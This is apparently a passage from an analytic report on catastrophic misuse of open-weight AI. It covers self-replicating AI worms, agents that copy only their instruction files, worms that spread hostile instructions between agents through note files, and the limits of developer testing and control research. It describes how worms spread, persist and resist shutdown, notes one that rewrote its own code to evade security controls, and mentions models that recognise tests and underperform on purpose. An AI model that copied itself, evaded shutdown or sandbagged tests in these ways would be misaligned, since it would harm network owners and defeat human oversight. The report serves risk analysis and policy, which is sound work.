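Guan and colleagues built a worm that could spread beyond GPU servers. When it took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed a copy of the model. On other machines, it installed only the harness, which sent prompts to a model running on another infected machine. This let ordinary office computers and small connected devices serve as bases for further attacks, even though they could not run the model themselves.

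The worm was released into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100 GPU. Over 15 runs of seven days each, with no human help, it gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, because the harness let it read the published warnings.

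Earlier researchers had dismissed models this small as too weak for such work. The models lose track of what they have already tried, write faulty code and lack specialised knowledge. Guan and colleagues compensated with an elaborate harness that broke each attack into phases, recorded failures, supplied relevant technical information and made the model abandon approaches that weren't working. Individual attacks still failed often. The worm succeeded largely because it had a week and many copies, so it could retry a difficult machine until an attack worked. A success rate per attempt, such as Palisade's, therefore understates what a worm can do with repeated attempts.

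Like Palisade's targets, every machine had at least one planted flaw, and no defensive software opposed the worm. The model behind the first copy ran on GPU machines outside the network, which stood in for earlier victims. The experiment is strong evidence that a worm could spread through a badly maintained company network once it was inside and had a processor to use. It doesn't show how many real networks would give a worm both a way in and a processor.

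#### Cheap household devices

A worm might not need data-centre hardware. Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) suggests that small models may be only months away from replicating across devices such as unbranded Android TV boxes, which are cheap, numerous and often poorly secured. A model with 9 billion weights got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested, from small hobbyist boards to data-centre processors. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, adds that the model's success rate at getting itself running rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next.

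Getting a model running is only one of the steps in spreading, and no model small enough to run on the target devices completed them all. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 completed every step, reaching all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, too many for the devices, and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The devices also had an entry point that required no password.

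Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close soon, because small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. That projection is based on general ability, but Palisade's results show that a model can hack well and still do badly at copying.

Speed is a bigger difficulty. Fifteen TV boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens per second, perhaps one word every three or four seconds. At that rate, Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours for the model with 9 billion weights, and 71 to 150 hours for one with about 26 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take some 6,300 years of an agent's time, but a growing number of copies would share that work. One group of 15 boxes would need about 17 doublings to reach two million. At four days per doubling, that would take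 about ten weeks, provided that enough vulnerable boxes existed and nobody cleaned them up.

Even then the worm would have very little computing power. Anthropic estimates that two million devices would provide about as much as 40 H100 processors. At the prices Palisade quotes, an attacker could rent that many for $100 to $160 an hour. Such a worm would therefore appeal mainly to someone who wanted a system that was hard to switch off, or who wanted the devices for something other than running a model, such as flooding websites with traffic.

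Outside experts disagreed about how worried to be. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but said nobody knows how likely it is. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who studied Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices, said he expects self-replicating models to appear. He said Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each one. AI could take over that work, so such attacks would take less effort but would not be new. Bailey also said the break-in Anthropic tested was trivial.

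### Agents that copy only their instructions

An agent can also spread without copying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes agents that copy only the text files containing their instructions and memory. In OpenClaw, the harness that MJ Rathbun used, the files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the harness itself, and a commercial provider can supply the model.

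The essay gives a harmless example in which a user asks an agent to copy itself. The agent uses the user's hosting account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the new agent. Current models can do each of these steps. This becomes worrying if the agent then pays for its own server and nobody is supervising it, as with the ownerless agents described earlier.

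An agent that spreads without copying its model's weights avoids most of the difficulty that Palisade's agents faced. Qwen3.5-122B's 119 gigabytes would take about 26 hours to send over a connection of 10 megabits per second, while the agent's other files, at 50 kilobytes, would take a fraction of a second. The new machine needs no GPU, and even a free hosting account may be enough. The agent can also use a much more capable model than it could copy to the new machine.

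The disadvantage is that every copy depends on the model's provider. A provider that recognises the agents' requests can block them all at once, wherever the copies are running. The essay lists three other ways to stop the agents: hosting companies can shut down their servers, financial companies can cut off their money, and defenders can exploit security flaws in the harness. A worm that carries its own model weights has no provider to block it, and if it runs on stolen machines, it has no hosting account to close and no bills to pay.

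Blocking is harder if the agent can change providers. MJ Rathbun's operator switched among several, and a self-copying agent could do the same with stolen keys, which Anthropic also considers a realistic threat. It could also switch to an open-weight model hosted elsewhere. The essay argued in March that only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent running for long, so a few companies had the power to stop it. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, so those companies probably have less of that power now.

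RepliBench also included this kind of agent, as an "API only" case. The essay predicts that such agents will appear sooner than agents that copy weights and do less harm, roughly on the scale of computer viruses, through scams, spam and stolen computing power. It also predicts a kind of natural selection, in which agents change their own files as they work and the versions that spread best become more common, whether or not anyone designed them to. It is hard to judge how far this would go, since most changes to an agent's instructions probably wouldn't help it spread.

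A related attack spreads text among agents that other people already run. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes how hostile instructions can be saved in an agent's note files, so that the agent reads them each time it starts and passes them on through shared messages. An earlier demonstration, Morris II, spread instructions among email assistants. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a similar attack in a much larger and more realistic collection of agents, though some models blocked it far better than others. The attacker needs no servers, because each victim pays for the agent that spreads the attack. But each victim can stop it by clearing the infected files, and a model provider can train its models to ignore such instructions.

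### Surviving a clean-up

Spreading quickly doesn't ensure that a system will last. Guan and colleagues' worm doesn't depend on any single machine. If defenders disconnect an infected GPU server, the other copies send their queries to another one, and they can attack the first server again once it has been cleaned. In the experiments, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls without being told to. But the simulated company never tried to remove the worm, so the experiments didn't test how well it would withstand removal.

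Ordinary malware suggests that removal can be difficult. In 2021 police and other agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to shut down Emotet, a widespread malicious program, but *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that it was spreading again within a year. Emotet's criminal operators could rebuild what the police had taken, though, while a worm without an operator would have to recover on its own. The longest of these experiments lasted a week, so there is little evidence about whether an AI system could keep adapting for months as defenders learned to recognise it and fixed the flaws it relied on.

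Worms that carry large models are also easier to notice because they move many gigabytes of data and keep processors busy. A worm that slowed down to avoid detection would give defenders more time to fix vulnerable machines. If many small infected devices relied on a few stolen GPUs, removing those GPUs would leave the devices unable to run the model until the worm found other GPUs.

An operator who launched such a system might not be able to stop it either. Palisade's copies each received the original prompt and acted on it independently, and no one had a way to call them back. An attacker could build in a stop command, but defenders might find and use it, so a cautious attacker has a reason to leave it out.

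## Who might run such systems, and how could the harm become catastrophic?

Most attackers would not want an AI system they couldn't stop. A ransomware gang needs to be able to end an attack when the victim pays, and a spy agency wants its access to stay secret. The harm an attacker's system could do therefore depends on who runs it and what they want, as well as on the model.

### Possible operators

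States have the most resources. They can pay to run the largest models, employ specialists for years and train models of their own. They also have a lot to lose, so the threat of retaliation can restrain them. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warn that this restraint could fail if governments can no longer tell who attacked them.

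Criminal groups mostly want money, which they can't collect from a victim who is dead or bankrupt. So they are more likely to cause a disaster by accident, for example by disabling a hospital's computers while patients depend on them. Some have large budgets. Zhang puts the campaigns of Conti, a ransomware group, at $1 million to $10 million.

Small ideological groups may want mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Zhang estimates that its sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, so money alone did not make the cult effective. Most terrorism is much cheaper. Zhang cites a study of 40 plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

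Lone individuals have the least money and help, but also the fewest associates who might report them.

An operator can also cause far more harm than they intended. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical robotics company in an armed conflict with governments. The company releases lethal pathogens, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it holds, but the bargaining fails and most people die. The paper classifies this as intentional killing because the company meant to kill, even though it presumably wanted a settlement.

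### Describing an attacker

Zhang found that several AI developers' safety policies describe attackers with labels like "terrorist" or "well-resourced", which don't specify what an attacker could do with a model. Zhang proposed using six attributes instead, each with four or five tiers. The last column of the table gives one of Zhang's examples, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology.

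| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Radicalised researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Writes prompts in existing apps | Makes breakthroughs in AI | 2 of 5: runs their own copy of a model |
| Prior domain knowledge (such as biology or hacking) | None | Mastery of the field | 3 of 5: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more people | 1 of 5: works alone |
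| Operational infrastructure | Equipment that anyone can get | Large, permanent facilities | 2 of 4: has access to a shared university laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5: one to six months |

This person already knows a lot of biology, so Zhang suggests that a model would help them more with planning and logistics than with facts. Zhang's other example is a group of five criminals who have more money and more skill with AI but know little about their targets. A model could supply that knowledge.

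The researcher's skill with AI is the least certain part of the profile. Zhang describes them as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest tier better than the second. At the lowest tier, they would have to use a hosted model, with its filters and monitoring, or rely on someone else's work. At the second, they could run a downloaded model without any provider seeing their requests, and even $1,000 would rent an older data-centre processor for 500 to 1,000 hours at the prices Palisade quotes.

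Tse and colleagues use a simpler scale with four tiers, based on what people can do to an open-weight model:

- Ordinary users run a model without changing its weights, using bypass tools that other people have published.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

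These tiers matter most in combination, because ordinary users can run models that a professional team has already altered. The radicalised researcher may therefore need little skill with AI, although laboratory experience can't be passed on by download.

### Attacks on infrastructure

An attack on one power company or hospital is a local crisis, because neighbouring organisations can help. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to disrupt many such organisations at once, so that repair crews and spare equipment ran short.

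The operator would first have many agents search for organisations with exposed, poorly maintained systems. The agents would break into as many as they could and stay hidden. They would then have to get from ordinary office networks to the computers that control physical equipment, and disrupt that equipment across these organisations at about the same time and for long enough to matter.

The main obstacle for an attacker is keeping access to enough of these control systems at once. Zhang cites 2025 figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before being detected. The median was 14 days. About 58% of intrusions lasted more than a week, but only 12% lasted more than six months. At those rates, an attacker who broke into 100 power companies and needed six months to prepare would still be inside about 12 of them. If agents cut the preparation to a week,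 the attacker would still be inside about 58. This is only a rough guide, since some intruders reveal themselves by demanding a ransom and others take great care to hide.

None of the recorded attacks came near this scale, but at least one developer has planned for the possibility. Magic, which builds AI for programming, described a danger level in its 2024 safety policy. At that level, someone as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

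### Help with biological weapons

Biological weapons feature heavily in discussions of the harm a few people could do because a disease that spreads from person to person could turn one small release into a global disaster. An attacker would have to plan the project, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen. AI systems can help most with planning and with solving problems that come up in the laboratory.

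Models already do well on written tests of this knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Zhang describes a March 2026 experiment on biosecurity questions in which novices with access to leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. Earlier studies had mostly found little or no benefit, but they were small and used weaker models. For legal and safety reasons, researchers can't test whether AI helps someone make an actual weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process.

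Open-weight models can be nearly as knowledgeable about biology as closed ones. In August 2025, the larger of OpenAI's downloadable models scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Several developers have added filters to their hosted models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, but people who download a model don't get those filters with it. Specialised biological tools have even less protection. Only 3% of the 375 tools in a survey cited by Bengio and colleagues had any safeguards.

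The physical work is the bottleneck, because an attacker needs regulated materials, suitable equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and find hard to write down. Zhang cites research that identifies tacit knowledge as a major constraint on past weapons programmes. AI systems can now supply some of it, but their advice doesn't fully replace practice. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen requests and refuse suspicious ones, an obstacle that an attacker can't remove by fine-tuning a model.

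### An AI system with a destructive goal

An operator could also give an AI system a destructive goal and leave it to find the means. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for AI systems to escape human control with severe consequences: sufficient ability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and access that gives them the opportunity. A hostile operator can supply the harmful tendency by choosing the goal, and can provide at least some of the access. Doubts that a model would ever develop destructive goals of its own are therefore less reassuring here. The outcome then depends on whether the system has enough ability and can gain any further access it needs.

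After the operator launched it, the system would have to obtain more computing power and money, survive attempts to shut it down, and find a way to do harm on a vast scale. It would probably try to attack infrastructure or use biological weapons, where it would face the same obstacles as a human attacker, or try to persuade people to act for it.

The main obstacle is that the system would have to keep making good decisions for months, with nobody to correct it, while people tried to stop it. ChaosGPT got no further than web searches and tweets, and the worm experiments described earlier lasted at most a week.

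Bengio warned that "one or a few genocidal humans" could build a rogue AI from a public recipe. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* treats it as almost guaranteed that someone's copy of a superintelligent AI will eventually go rogue, whether or not its owner tells it to. Both arguments depend on such a system existing and being widely available. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues judged that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival. They added that this might reflect only the technology of the time. Models have improved considerably since then.

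### Is one willing person enough?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have eliminated those materials, and some people would have used the bomb out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion.

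Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

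Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. The number needed to do so depends on the technology. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen capable of killing billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success by one team would be enough to destroy it.

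The argument can be put as a formula. If N people are able to attempt an attack, and each has a probability p of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 10,000 able people and a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the chance that at least one acts is 63%. Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. His figure is a share of the population, not a yearly rate, but the table includes one in a million as a lower value of p.

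| People able to attempt an attack | Chance of an attempt if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of an attempt if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

The number of people able to cause catastrophic harm matters as much as their willingness, and AI seems most likely to change the number. A sceptical reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers. It also warns that policy designed around unlikely extremes may turn out badly. The lack of a documented trend is a good reason to doubt that the world has already become more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence about future inventions, which are Bostrom's main concern.

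### Testing the calculation

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they influence each other. Attackers share ideologies and recruit friends, and Bostrom expects a first attack to make others more likely to consider one. Suppose nobody is willing in nine years out of ten, and in the other year each of the 10,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying. Attempts still average one a year, but the chance of at least one in a randomly chosen year falls from 63% to 10%. There would be about ten attempts in the bad year, which might be harder to handle than one a year for ten years.

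An attempt is also not a success. If each attempt has a probability s of succeeding, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p × s)^N

If only 1% of attempts succeed, the 63% chance of an attempt each year becomes a 1% chance of a successful attack, or about 10% over a decade. That would still be a very high risk if success meant billions of deaths. But the risk depends heavily on s, the share of attempts that succeed, which the simple version of the argument leaves out. Each of the bottlenecks described above lowers s, N, or both.

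The link between skill and intent could matter just as much. People who can do difficult laboratory work have usually trained for years, and most have careers and colleagues they would not want to lose. If that makes them ten times less likely to attempt an attack, the 63% falls to about 10%. Many people who do want to kill may be too impatient for a long project. In the American terrorism cases Zhang cites, about one in five attackers planned for ten days or less.

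AI could weaken this protection. If a model enabled untrained people to do the work, N would rise. The average p would rise too, because these people would not have had the training that may have made the others less dangerous. An agent that could manage a long project might also make up for its operator's impatience.

### Which obstacles will last?

The physical steps will likely remain an obstacle the longest. A better model can't produce a restricted material on its own, but it can help someone make fewer mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can already operate some laboratory equipment. As laboratories become more automated, the need for hands-on skill will probably protect people less, and control over materials and equipment will matter more.

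Limited computing power is a less durable obstacle, and it restricts some attacks more than others. A shortage would barely slow someone seeking a biological weapon, because asking a model a few hundred questions about a laboratory problem takes very little computing. It would do more to limit an operator who wanted to attack infrastructure with thousands of agents, though that limit weakens as smaller models improve.

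People who seek mass death are rare, and better models don't necessarily make them more common. But their rarity offers less protection as more people become able to cause it. Halving p, the chance that any one capable person makes an attempt, reduces the chance of at least one attempt from 63% to 39% when 10,000 people are capable, but leaves it close to 100% when a million are. Bostrom makes a similar point about technologies whose destructive power nobody can predict, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. He sees more promise in screening people who apply to work in certain laboratories during the early years of a dangerous technology, when few others can use it.

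Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group and that researchers have paid little attention to why people join it. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant share of its members, and that opposing totalitarianism would reduce the danger. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the proposal is still a hypothesis.

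The disagreement affects what governments should do. Bostrom concludes that only very effective preventive policing would be enough for technologies that a single person could use to destroy a city. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges serious objections but mostly leaves them aside. Ćirković warns that greater surveillance could radicalise people, which would increase p.

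Better-equipped defenders are the one obstacle that could grow stronger as models improve. People defending against a destructive AI system would have AI systems of their own, including closed models more capable than any an attacker could download. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model is acceptable can depend on how resilient a society is. But a downloadable model is available in fragile societies too, and a pathogen released in one country can spread to others.

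Whether defenders will keep pace with attackers is uncertain, partly because defenders have to be more careful. A hospital has to know that a defensive agent won't shut down the wrong machine, while an attacker can launch an unreliable agent and try again if it fails. Bengio and colleagues note that no standard method exists for checking the quality of AI security tools, which makes it hard to adopt them in critical sectors such as power or healthcare. Generous and colleagues also observe that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

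## Where do evaluation-based rules depend on a cooperating developer?

Most rules meant to prevent catastrophic misuse apply to the companies that build AI models. A company tests its model and uses the results to help decide what protection the model needs and whether to release it. Many companies have adopted such rules voluntarily, and California and the European Union have made parts of them law. An attacker with a downloaded or stolen model doesn't submit it for testing or report to anyone, so the rules affect that attacker only through decisions a developer made earlier.

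### From test to decision

Zhang describes company safety policies as if-then commitments. If a model's tested ability crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards it chose in advance or limits the release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company first considers how a model could contribute to severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Before release, it runs automated tests of related skills. A high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed a threshold, so the company also looks at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get the model to do dangerous work.

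It then compares the evidence with a set of tiers. For hacking, a model in the lowest tier gives help similar to what is publicly available, or assists with known methods of attack. A model in the middle tier lets small groups do much more than they otherwise could, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the top tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

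OpenAI matches its safeguards to the level of risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it doesn't deploy the model until it has added more protection. It documents the results in a report, and for its most capable models it considers every six months whether the report needs updating.

A model called Astra went through part of this process in August 2026, before its release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its separate safety policy. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited Astra's results and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI has since released Astra, so reaching a high threshold doesn't necessarily keep a model off the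 market. A company can still release one as a hosted model if it judges the safeguards good enough.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents.

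The EU AI Act places similar duties on companies that provide "general-purpose models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's Code of Practice, which involves assessing and reducing serious risks, protecting the model against theft and keeping a safety report up to date. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both laws.

Neither law requires a regulator to examine the evidence before a company can sell an AI system, as regulators do for new medicines. Zhang found in June 2026 that governments had mostly required companies to be open about the risks of hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and had let the companies choose the technical measures.

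Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation that would require government agencies or licensed outside bodies to test frontier models. Regulators could then block a model's release, or even a company's internal use of it, if the risk was unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei writes in the essay setting out the proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. That is largely true of a hosted model, but with a downloaded model it also depends on what the operator does to those safeguards.

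### Four assumptions

Testing a model makes the public safer only if someone submits the model, the tested system resembles the one people later use, someone can enforce the result, and the operator leaves the safeguards on. The table compares these conditions with four ways an attacker could get a model.

| Assumption | Downloaded weights | Stolen weights | Stolen access | Secretly trained model |
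|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone submits the model | The developer may test the original, but nobody submits altered copies | The developer probably tests it, though a thief might take it first | Yes | No |
| The tested system resembles the one in use | Only until someone changes the weights or harness | The weights match at first, but the provider's filters are missing | Mostly, though the attacker may use a better harness | There is no tested system |
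| Someone can enforce the result | Only before release | Against the developer, but not the thief | The provider can, once it notices the theft | Only if the authorities find the project |
| The operator leaves the safeguards on | The operator can remove them | The operator can remove them | The operator can't remove them but may get around them | The operator decides whether to build any |

Evaluation-based rules work best against an attacker with a stolen account, who still has to get past the provider's filters and can lose access. They don't work at all against a secret training project, but few attackers could afford one. Downloaded weights are the largest gap in practice, because they are free and the developer may have followed every rule before publishing them.

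Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model creates a system that no one has tested. SB 53 and the EU AI Act both use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models they cover. This is a reasonable way to identify the companies that build the most powerful models, but it works poorly for identifying people who alter those models, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing.

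#### Safeguards that need a host

Many safeguards that companies add after a worrying test result work only on a hosted model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to use filters, vet the trusted users who may bypass them, pay outsiders to report ways around them, and watch for new threats. Anthropic also has security measures to prevent theft of the weights.

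A developer that publishes its weights can't use most of this list. If its model crosses the same threshold, it can try to remove the dangerous ability before release or keep the weights private. Because open-weight developers can't add protection later, Tse and colleagues recommend that they act on less alarming test results than developers of hosted models would. They also note that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

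Anthropic's policy addresses theft by recommending that developers make a strong case that neither use of their products nor stolen weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. But in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders under pressure from a state from the attackers its main security standard had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model. It also expected the danger from weapons to come from many people using an unguarded model, and thought a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the model private, but a thief who posts it online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA weights, could give a very large number of people an unguarded model.

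#### Who enforces the result?

A company usually judges for itself whether it has crossed one of its own thresholds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some outside experts thought the company might already have crossed one of its red lines, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026). The experts couldn't make OpenAI apply its policy.

Competition makes voluntary enforcement harder. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

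GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of Anthropic's commitments still apply regardless of what competitors do, including the protections against chemical and biological misuse. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance of safety.

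The new policy also allows arguments about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If Anthropic considers the overall danger from the industry's models to be high, it can still justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks. It then has to publish a further analysis and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Dangerous open-weight models could therefore affect decisions about closed ones, because a new hosted model appears to add less risk when attackers can already do more with a downloaded one.

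Legal penalties would give a company a stronger reason to follow the rules, but they can't reverse a release. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

### Tests give only a lower bound

Even a careful developer can't use tests to show that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can prove a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test system can do at least that much, but when a model fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or prompted it badly.

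In one set of hacking tests on a common type of memory flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A company that had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with the model.

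Barnett and Thiergart think tests could still, in principle, be enough to assess misuse. Testers don't have to find everything a model could do, as long as they are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of it. A developer has some advantages because it can fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks and test versions that have had no safety training. It loses these advantages when the weights become public or are stolen, since attackers can then do the same. Attackers can also keep trying for years after the developer's tests have ended and use harnesses that didn't exist at release.

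Tests are also unreliable as an early warning. Companies look for easier skills they expect to appear before dangerous ones, to give themselves time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that both could appear together, or that the dangerous skill could arrive before the next scheduled test. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. They worry most about this when the model has harmful goals of its own. It matters less for an attacker's system, because an attacker benefits only from abilities they can get the model to use.

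Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about the safety of advanced AI. But the companies have since accepted much of their argument. OpenAI's framework treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model might do in the real world. OpenAI adds a safety margin, and has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had.

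Anthropic has had similar difficulty. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It also wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident about this, and that the decision relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Zhang adds that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as another limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

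David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. Krueger didn't expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future.

When a company can't rule out a dangerous ability in a hosted model, it can assume the worst, add filters, monitor use and relax the restrictions if they turn out to be unnecessary. An open-weight developer can't undo publication, so it must either withhold a model that may be harmless or publish one that may be dangerous. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing the most dangerous version of the model they can make, though that too gives only a lower bound on how dangerous it could be.

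### Control research and careless operators

Research on AI control has a similar gap. Control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it has harmful goals, for example by monitoring what it does and limiting what it can reach. These methods protect people only if whoever runs the model wants to use them. A company or government racing to build better AI might skip some precautions, but it would probably keep others, because it has a lot to lose and the resources to take them. A hobbyist with a downloaded model might not bother with any, and an attacker might deliberately give an agent as much freedom as possible.

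This matters less if the leading companies encounter each danger first and warn everyone before open-weight models catch up. But they may keep quiet for commercial reasons, and researchers disagree about what behaviour would count as a serious warning. Even after a warning, other developers could keep publishing weights, and one capable open-weight model would be enough to supply every attacker. Governments would also have to act within the open-weight lag of half a year, which is very little time to pass a national law and even less to negotiate an international agreement.

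Control researchers can reply that they design their methods for developers who want them, and don't assume that every developer does. They can also argue that controlled models are valuable even when uncontrolled ones exist. If the most powerful developers keep their own models under control, they can use those models to defend against attackers' systems, compete with them for resources and do safety research.

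The reply is persuasive as a reason to do control research, but it is less reassuring about attackers, because even on its terms the methods won't directly restrain an attacker's system. Protection then depends on whether the controlled models stay ahead of the attacker's and whether the people under attack can use them in time. A water company, for example, doesn't benefit from a better model that it can't afford or isn't permitted to use.

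### Leaving out loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they identify for open-weight models because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing a model's weights makes this risk worse than offering the model as a hosted service. They would add it if such evidence appeared. However, the set of unacceptable outcomes they adopt from an earlier framework does include loss of control.

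The disagreement is partly about definitions. Tse and colleagues cover misuse in detail, and an agent that an attacker launches and directs counts as misuse. The omission matters more for an agent that its operator launches and abandons, or that a careless operator can no longer stop, because only the provider of a hosted model could still cut it off.

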